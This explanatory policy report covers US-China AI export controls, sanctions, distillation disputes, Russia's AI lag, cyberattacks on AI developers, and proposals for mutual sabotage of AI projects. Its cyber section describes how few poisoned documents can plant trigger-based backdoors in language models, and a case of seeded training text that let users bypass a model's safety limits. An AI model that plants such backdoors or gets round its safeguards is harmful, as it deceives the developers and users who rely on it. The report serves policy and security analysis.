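On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions in the Ding case on Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the company Ding had founded, on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to it. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens the country's security or economy. It was only the second use of the act, and the first against Chinese companies, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) of 2 November.

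American developers accuse Zhipu (also called Z.AI), Moonshot and Alibaba of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and credits changes to the model's architecture.

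The United States does not appear to have put any developer on the Entity List, or frozen its assets, for distillation. The trade-secrets act may fit this conduct badly, since a company that sells its model's answers to the public would struggle to argue that they are secret. It would be easier to argue this about the hidden reasoning that OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot tried to extract. An order of 20 October 2026 removed DeepSeek's products from American federal civilian systems because of concern that users' data might reach the Chinese government, rather than because of distillation, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) of 26 October.

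The biggest change of 2026 restricted rented computing power. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia and use them over the internet. Since 19 November the bureau has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about 20 other restricted countries. Operators of foreign data centres also need American permission to start renting out chips they already have in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who already had such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027.

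The bureau sets the threshold in a unit that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, released in December 2024, which would take 750 similar chips about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to train a modest model without a licence, but current flagship models need far more.

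The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips there. It also repeals a Biden-era plan that would have required licences worldwide and controlled the export of model weights. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers in countries outside a list of close partners, including Israel, face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

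Days later the bureau put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, on the Entity List with six other companies in Southeast Asia. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users but did not claim that they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

### What the measures did to Chinese developers

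Zhipu is the usual example of a failed listing. The bureau listed it in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. About six months later, with $1.5 billion from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state funds, it released GLM-4.5, one of the strongest open models of the time. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, treats this as proof that export restrictions are counterproductive. But it also notes that the model ran on eight Nvidia H20s, so the release is weak evidence of how Zhipu would have fared without American hardware. It does show that a listing can't stop a developer with rich domestic investors and a supply of chips.

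In 2025 the chip shortage hurt Chinese companies more in serving users than in training models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked among the best open models that July, but was so slow that the company publicly acknowledged the complaints. Partly for this reason, Chinese developers published their models for anyone to download, which let companies abroad with plenty of chips run them.

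Smuggling filled part of the gap. About $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in roughly three months from April 2025, according to Mint. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, and a company that depends on them can't easily plan a data centre years ahead. But the supply is enough to keep a few developers competitive, and smuggling is one reason the United States has turned its attention to dealers in Southeast Asia.

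Replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones has been harder. Chinese authorities urged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors. According to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but the team could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's to run the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on this.

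The restrictions on rented chips may do more damage than any earlier measure. Moonshot trains on rented machines and prefers foreign providers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). That could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, to the middle of 2027. Moonshot also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to a report by The Information cited in *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026).

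This estimate is a forecast from an unnamed source and assumes a complete cut-off. The bureau will consider licence applications case by case, so it may allow some existing contracts to continue. Moonshot is also looking for chips in Europe, but the rule applies worldwide, so the licence requirement would still apply there.

Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late, but the American government is only partly responsible. Zhipu had planned to release it in November 2026, and a rule that took effect on 19 November cannot explain much of the delay before then. One of Reuters' sources blamed better safeguards against distillation, which American companies had built themselves. The restrictions on rented chips could now push the launch into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, expects the safeguards to slow the refinement of existing models and the limits on rented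 chips to hold back the large training runs behind new ones.

### Russia's lag

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have banned sales of advanced chips to the whole country, and the US Treasury has frozen the American assets of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its two leading AI developers. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said on 29 September 2026 that the difficulty of buying modern processors was the biggest reason Russia lags behind the United States and China in AI. "Both we and Yandex suffer from this," he said, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

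Russian companies still get some chips through intermediaries. The Russian IT expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that imports are expensive and take indirect routes because buyers first have to find a seller who does not fear sanctions. The leading Russian supercomputers run on Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, and those that Ukrainian drones may have destroyed in October 2026 will be hard to replace. Sberbank is negotiating with Chinese chipmakers, but its deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, considers Nvidia's dominance in software an even bigger problem than chip supply, because most AI developers write for its CUDA platform.

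Estimates of the resulting lag differ widely. Sberbank estimates that it and Yandex trail the global leaders by up to nine months, while the Council on Foreign Relations article cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of as much as three to five years. Neither source is neutral. Sberbank sells an AI model, GigaChat, and has an interest in presenting it as nearly up to date. The estimates may also measure different things. A company can match last year's best results fairly quickly by using published methods and open models, even if its country is years away from producing such results first. The longer estimate fits better with the age of Russia's hardware and the departure of its engineers, though nine months could be about right for some everyday chatbot tasks.

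It is also unclear how much of the lag is due to sanctions, since Russia was not a leader in AI before 2022 and the war drove engineers abroad. According to the Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026), sanctions made foreign-hosted services hard for Russians to use and, together with laws on storing personal data in Russia, concentrated the country's computing in a few domestic data centres. This concentration matters for later attacks. Ukraine, by contrast, moved its most important government systems to American cloud providers in 2022.

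### China's answers

China has built legal tools that resemble the American ones. Its unreliable entity list bans foreign organisations from trade and investment in China. The South China Morning Post reported that China added 14 organisations to the list in October 2025, including TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to analyse them. Under a separate anti-sanctions law, China listed 113 parties in 2024 and 39 in 2025, according to *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm notes that most of the companies were arms makers with no civilian business in China, so the listings did little harm to either side.

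The controls on rare earths were much more effective. China announced broad controls the day it listed TechInsights, ten days after the American rule on subsidiaries. Within about a month, it had agreed to suspend them in exchange for the suspension of that rule. China dominates the supply of these metals much as the United States and its allies dominate advanced chips. The officials who held back DeepSeek's listing reportedly feared another clash of this kind.

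China has also acted against foreign chipmakers. In 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American company Micron, and in December 2024 its competition authority opened an investigation of Nvidia. In August 2025 Beijing warned Chinese AI companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, just after Washington had allowed its sale again, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The warning hurts Chinese developers in the short run, since the H20 would have relieved their chip shortage, but Beijing seems willing to accept that to secure customers for Huawei.

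Other Chinese replies have matched the American step more closely. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and two weeks later China imposed export or procurement restrictions on 56 American organisations, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). A week after the sanctions in the Ding case, China published draft rules against foreigners who steal Chinese trade secrets. The rules would let the commerce ministry stop offending companies from investing or trading in China, bar their staff from entering the country and revoke work permits.

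### Disputes over legality

A state may generally refuse to sell its own goods to foreigners, but whether it may restrict what companies in other countries sell is a harder question. In 1982 the European Community protested when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that the United States had no jurisdiction over what European companies made in Europe. The United States withdrew the measure within months.

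The foreign direct product rule raises the same objection, and the rule on rented chips goes further. Under it, a Malaysian company may need American permission to rent out machines it owns in Malaysia to a customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve. The United States argues that its export law still applies to the chips wherever they are. Most companies comply because they could otherwise lose their supply of American chips. China's foreign ministry says that the Entity List itself "seriously violates international law", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

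Some governments have passed blocking laws, which forbid companies under their jurisdiction to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The European Union adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. China issued blocking rules in January 2021, and its anti-sanctions law of that June lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A chip supplier that does business in both China and the United States could break Chinese law by obeying American law. Many companies fear the American penalties more, and a supplier can often stop selling without saying why.

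China has also challenged the American chip controls under trade law, bringing a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. WTO rules restrict export bans, but a member may take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that only the country invoking this exception can judge whether it applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and held that it could check whether an emergency existed. A panel might therefore hear China's complaint, but China would have trouble getting a binding ruling. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to work since December 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing to it.

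Companies also complain about how the United States decides whom to sanction or blacklist. MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Ding's company and said that it had heard nothing from the American government before the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the law on export controls exempts the bureau from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments. The law also rules out most ordinary court review. Officials defend the secrecy by saying that a company with advance notice could stock up on chips. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but removal requires a unanimous vote, while adding a name requires only a majority.

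Courts have more say over some other lists. In January 2021 the Pentagon named the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in AI and 5G and a state award to its founder. Xiaomi sued. In March a federal judge found the Pentagon's case too weak and blocked the ban, and two months later the Pentagon removed the company from the list.

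## Cyber operations against AI developers and their suppliers

Cyber operations target the computers of AI developers or of the companies that supply their chips and cloud services. The attacker may want to steal something, interrupt the work or corrupt a model without anyone noticing. How much an attack would delay an AI programme depends greatly on its aim.

### Theft, interruption and corruption

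Stealing model weights, training data or research notes harms the victim by helping the thief, without slowing the victim's own training. The victim may never notice. Stolen weights lose much of their value once better models appear, perhaps within a year, but stolen training methods can be useful for longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country is unlikely to gain a huge lead if rivals can steal its weights and are skilled enough to use and improve them. Thieves also need chips, and the Chinese developers that struggled to serve their own models in 2025 would have had the same trouble with a stolen one.

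A company notices an interruption to a training run within minutes and usually loses little work. Suppose it plans a 90-day run and saves the model's state every four hours. If an intruder stops the run at a random moment, the company loses an average of two hours of work. If restarting takes another six hours, the total delay is eight hours, or about 0.4% of the planned run. To cause a 30-day delay, the intruder would have to stop the run 90 times, or about once a day, and the company would probably discover how the intruder was getting in long before then.

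Training runs already withstand frequent interruptions. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, most caused by faulty hardware. It still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost less than 20 minutes per interruption on average.

An intruder could cause a longer delay by breaking machines. If a quarter of the chips in the example failed permanently halfway through, the remaining 45 days of work would take about 60, a delay of 15 days unless the company had spares. But few cyber operations are known to have destroyed equipment, and the best-known one, Stuxnet, took years to prepare. The company might also add to the delay if it found the intruder and shut everything down to search for hidden changes. A ten-day shutdown would last 30 times as long as the original interruption.

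Suppliers can be more vulnerable to interruption than AI developers, because a chip factory cannot restore a half-finished chip from a backup. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry, malicious software that the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, spread through TSMC's factories after a mistake in installing a new machine. Production took about three days to recover, and TSMC expected to lose about 3% of that quarter's revenue. Nobody appears to have targeted TSMC, so a deliberate attack might do more damage.

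Corruption changes the training data, the software or the weights so that the model is weaker or has a hidden behaviour. If the corruption in the example started on day 30 and the company found it on day 60, the company would lose 30 days of training by going back to a clean save. If it found the corruption only after releasing the model, it might have to repeat the entire run and check everything that customers had done with the model in the meantime. A single intrusion could therefore delay the company by months without damaging any hardware.

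### Could a developer miss a corrupted model?

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes attacks that make a model less capable from attacks that plant a specific malicious behaviour in it. It considers a weakened model fairly easy for a developer to detect, because the model will do badly on standard tests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more optimistic about the attacker's chances, noting that the results of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong.

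However, developers can predict some of these results. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. A company that makes such forecasts would probably investigate a large shortfall. It might accept a small one, but that would do the attacker little good. This limits covert sabotage, though less so when a developer is trying an untested method and has no reliable forecast to compare with the result.

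A backdoor is harder to find because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers an American government research programme on the problem, warns that backdoors stay dormant during normal testing. It also says that no single organisation can realistically vet all the outside data and models it uses.

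The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest published experiment on planting backdoors in training data, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

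Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of documents the attacker controlled, rather than their share of the training data. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to attack.

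Gibberish is simple and fairly harmless, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the experiment's pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In a separate test with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The experiment also did not test whether a backdoor would survive post-training, the later stage in which a developer turns a raw model into a usable assistant. A follow-up paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that more harmful backdoors could survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal them. Those models are also far smaller than the leading ones, some of which probably have a trillion parameters or more.

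In both experiments, the researchers put the malicious documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the data was always the attacker's main difficulty. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to its documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. But the defender has this advantage only if it carries out those inspections, and it may not know what to look for.

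A state might be able to corrupt a foreign model without the developer noticing, but there is little evidence on whether it could slow the developer down. A good backdoor leaves the model's abilities intact, so it would be more useful for spying through the model or disabling it in a crisis than for delaying a rival's progress. Even suspicion of a backdoor could do harm, because a government that doubts its best model may not dare to use it in its armed forces.

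### The public record

No state is publicly known to have damaged a foreign company's training run. Banerjee and Aarne thought such sabotage unlikely at current levels of AI capability, but expected it to become plausible once AI is central to developing weapons. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about intrusions and well-hidden corruption looks like an accident. Public analysis can also take decades to appear, as with fast16, where it came about 20 years after the code was written.

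On 27 January 2025, as its app became the most downloaded in the United States, DeepSeek said that "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services had forced it to limit new registrations. Chinese state media later quoted a security company that had traced some of the attacks to American internet addresses. This is weak evidence of who was responsible, because an attacker anywhere can use a computer in America. DeepSeek did not publicly name a culprit. The attacks disrupted its service for a few days, but DeepSeek did not report any damage to its training or models.

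On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator said American AI experts had said the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. American legislators had recently proposed a law that would require exporters to build location checks into such chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors, and the regulator published no technical proof. The allegation also suited Beijing's campaign to move Chinese developers to domestic chips. The fear is still reasonable, because a supplier that could switch off its chips from abroad could interrupt a whole country's AI programmes at once, although it would lose its customers' trust by doing so.

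There is more evidence of spying, though much of it concerns suppliers or has no firm link to a government. In January 2024 Microsoft, which rents out computing power for AI, said hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had read the emails of some senior staff. The hackers seem to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about them. In 2025 the security company Proofpoint reported that three hacking groups aligned with the Chinese state had targeted Taiwan's chip industry that spring.

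The known cases at AI developers are more ambiguous. Axios's *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that a Chinese-speaking group sent malicious emails to fewer than ten people connected with a leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint, which found the emails, did not name the organisation. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message system and took details of its research, but the company's executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Linwei Ding had legitimate access as a Google employee, and the judge dismissed the espionage charges against him.

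Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official quoted in OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), expected AI companies to face over the next five years what chipmakers had faced over the previous five. He added that even companies that take the problem seriously are being hacked.

The US government has attributed one kind of copying, distillation, more firmly. In a joint warning in September 2026, the country's cybersecurity agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI named six Chinese companies and judged that the copying had occurred "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered it. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July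 to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The agencies' advice to American companies is more unusual than the accusation. Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggest secretly redirecting suspected copiers' requests to weaker models, and altering the answers once a company has confirmed malicious copying. A Chinese developer that trained on those answers would get a worse model without knowing why. This is hardly comparable to breaking into a foreign data centre, since the American company would be acting on its own computers in response to a breach of its terms of service. Still, the US government has publicly recommended a way to degrade the data that foreign competitors use for training.

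Banerjee and Aarne also describe how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safety limits. If one person can do this, an intelligence agency presumably can too. But the attack weakened only those limits, and there is no sign that it slowed DeepSeek's work.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

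Attackers used AI much more heavily as 2026 went on. In February Google reported that state-backed groups had come to rely on language models to research victims and write code, but that the models had not yet brought a "paradigm shift" (ITPro, *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*). By September Anthropic was describing operations in which AI carried out or coordinated most of the work under human supervision. In one, a group used AI at nearly every stage of its attacks on Ukrainian officials. Its methods resembled those of the Russian hackers who broke into Microsoft.

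The change may be smaller than these reports suggest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable cases the company found, which it says are not typical. On the other hand, only one of the operations, a case of distillation, used Anthropic's most capable models, so the other attackers were working with weaker tools than the best available.

Controlled tests give a better idea of what the stronger models can do. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in three of ten attempts. No staff were defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that AI could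 take over the network of a small, poorly defended company by itself once it had a foothold there. A leading AI developer should be considerably harder to attack.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a Critical model is roughly one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI rated its own model, but it also restricted access because of the rating. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

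Such restrictions favour the governments and companies with access. According to Alexander Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026), China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in September 2026 as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. If American agencies can use better models than Chinese developers can, they might find it easier to break into a Chinese AI company than Chinese agencies would to break into an American one. Distillation and stolen weights would narrow that gap.

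Software owners can also use the same models to find and repair flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a well-funded project, perhaps with state backing, could put so many AI systems to work fixing its software that even a determined state could not easily get in, though they say nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence. The possibility is worth taking seriously because a developer can search its own code before an attacker sees it, and can use its best model to do so before anyone else has access to that model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that states have rarely managed severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, even during wars.

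But the companies with the best models are not yet hard to penetrate. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. A company needs level 4 to withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 to withstand their top-priority operations. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm its report. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3. Even if both are at level 3, a capable state that made either one a priority could probably get in.

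Better bug-fixing would solve only part of the problem, because employees with legitimate access and hackers with stolen passwords don't need a flaw in the software. AI can help to spot unusual behaviour by staff, but developers also give AI systems broad access to their code and data, and a corrupted system could misuse that access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" (harmful behaviour that someone has planted in a model) as low, but outsiders can't easily check that rating.

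Strong security also slows research, because a company has to isolate its training systems and limit who can see the code. Companies will hesitate to do this while their competitors don't. A well-funded project might therefore become hard to penetrate within a few years, but probably only if its government or customers insist on it. It would also have to start early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a company could reach level 4 or 5 with quick fixes over a few months, and an intruder who already has access may keep it while the defences improve.

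### Who did it, and what were they preparing?

A victim that finds an intruder still has to work out who sent them. Investigators usually compare the intruder's software, servers and habits with those in earlier cases. For example, the emails that Proofpoint found in 2024 carried malware nearly identical to samples from an earlier campaign in Asia. Such a match can link two attacks to the same group, but it may not show which government, if any, ordered them. A careful attacker can also copy another group's methods.

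AI can make cyber operations both harder and easier to attribute. The Russia-linked group that Anthropic described had reportedly built a system that rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it, which gives investigators less to compare. But hackers who use a commercial AI service leave a record of their requests with the company that runs it, which is how Anthropic could watch the operation in detail. A state can avoid leaving this record by running an open model on its own machines.

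A government may also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so investigators looking for a saboteur would find many suspicious faults. If relations with a rival were already tense, officials might believe the rival was responsible before engineers had found the cause.

Correctly identifying an intruder does not establish its purpose. An intruder who can read a company's files often has much of the access needed to change or delete them, and spies and saboteurs can use the same survey of a network. In 2017, the political scientist Ben Buchanan called a version of this problem the cybersecurity dilemma. A state may break into a rival's network just to find out whether it is in danger, but the rival can't be sure and may respond as if it were under attack.

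Investigators can sometimes infer the purpose of an intrusion from its target. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into energy, water and transport networks. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt the networks in a future conflict, partly because the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. China denied involvement. Inferring purpose from the target works poorly for an AI developer, because its research is valuable to spies and its training runs are also an obvious target for saboteurs.

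Governments may not agree on how serious the theft of a model is. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scale of hostile acts against AI projects. They place stealing model weights above ordinary spying, alongside covertly degrading a training run. A government that thinks of theft as routine intelligence work might not expect the victim to treat it as sabotage.

The victim also has little time to decide. Suppose that in the last week of an important training run, a company finds an intruder who can alter its training software. It can stop the run and lose several days, or continue and risk producing a model it can't trust. Its government has to decide whether to protest or retaliate before anyone knows whether the intruder changed anything. Rivals have the strongest reason to spy at this point, because this is when they most want to know what the new model can do.

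## Proposals to stop dangerous AI projects by sabotage or force, 2023 to 2025

Some people who fear superintelligence think governments should be ready to attack projects that might build it, and should say so in advance so that nobody misreads an attack. Some of them would let each government decide which projects are too dangerous, while others would settle this in a treaty.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

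In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign. He explained in an article for TIME on 29 March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, that he thought the letter asked for too little.

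Yudkowsky believes that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people using methods like today's, everyone on Earth will most likely die. He argues that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that a company might cross the dangerous threshold without noticing. Engineers could not learn from this failure as they normally do, because nobody would survive it. He thinks solving this problem could easily take 30 years. Companies that see the danger continue anyway because they expect that others would continue if they stopped.

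He concludes that governments should ban new large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for their own armed forces. They should shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster anyway, he writes, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He adds that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

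Some readers took this as a preference for nuclear war, including Vice in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky said he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first and that he supports the taboo against it. He wanted governments to accept the risk that the other country might answer a conventional airstrike with nuclear weapons. He also denied calling for violence by individuals. He argued that all laws and treaties ultimately depend on force, but that people can foresee lawful force and avoid it. He develops this point in a later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

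Yudkowsky was so explicit because he wanted to keep states from misjudging each other's intentions. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe that a large Russian training run could kill everyone, and Russia threatens to answer any airstrike with nuclear weapons. If Russia wrongly expects them to back down, the result could be a nuclear war that nobody wanted. A clear warning might persuade Russia not to build the cluster. He points out that the warning would matter just as much if the three countries were wrong about the danger, because Russia would still need to know what they would do.

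Whether an airstrike on a data centre is worth the risk of nuclear war depends mostly on how likely the data centre is to cause human extinction. Suppose the strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a third of humanity, an expected loss of about 1.7% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a government should not strike if it puts the risk of extinction from the data centre at 1%, but should if it puts that risk at 10%. The case for striking also assumes that the strike would end the danger, and past strikes on nuclear sites have often only delayed the programmes.

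Yudkowsky concedes that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cites as a precedent the Israeli raid on Osirak, which he thinks may have kept Iraq from getting the bomb. The raid shows that a state may be willing to strike, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right that it set off the Iraqi weapons programme, it is poor evidence that a strike would work. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal.

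### The argument for mutual sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy relies on rivalry between states rather than a worldwide ban. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and no country could verify that the others had stopped.

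They also reject the idea of an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, which a congressional commission had recommended in 2024. China could watch such a project by satellite, they argue, and would not wait quietly for it to succeed. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and the argument for it has six steps:

1. A superintelligence could invent new weapons quickly, perhaps including ways to find every nuclear submarine or stop every incoming missile. A state that controlled it might dominate even nuclear-armed rivals, so its success would threaten their survival.
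2. The fastest route to superintelligence is to let AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a state that did this at full speed would probably lose control of the result, which would threaten everyone.
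3. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to fail, and they have to act before it finishes.
4. They can do this fairly easily, because the project needs large data centres, power, complex software and many employees.
5. A state that is considering a bid for dominance can foresee the sabotage. It expects to pay for the project and then lose it, so it holds back.
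6. The result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. States do not have to negotiate a treaty first, because it is enough that they all recognise their situation.

A government needs to accept only one of the first two steps to feel threatened, so the argument can still hold when governments disagree a good deal about AI. But a government that expects gradual progress, and whose own companies are a few months behind the leader, may accept neither. Critics have since challenged several steps, and the authors have replied.

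Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a description of how AI superpowers already relate to each other and as a policy. The CAIS Action Fund officially backs the policy. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's director, Varun Krovi, says that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". The description has less support. AI companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, but no known sabotage of a training run has followed. Perhaps no project has yet come close enough to provoke an attack, or perhaps few governments believe the first two steps.

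### From spying to open conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder with five rungs. At the bottom, intelligence agencies spy on a developer to learn what it is building. On the second rung, insiders or hackers covertly sabotage the project by making a training run produce a disappointing model or making hardware fail more often. If this is not enough, a state may openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The fourth rung is a kinetic strike on the same kinds of site. At the top, the conflict spreads to attacks on many data centres at once, or to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

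*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that kinetic strikes are probably unnecessary. It recommends that states develop more ways to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so that leaders have options to use before missiles. It especially favours attacks that leave few signs, because these cause little diplomatic damage.

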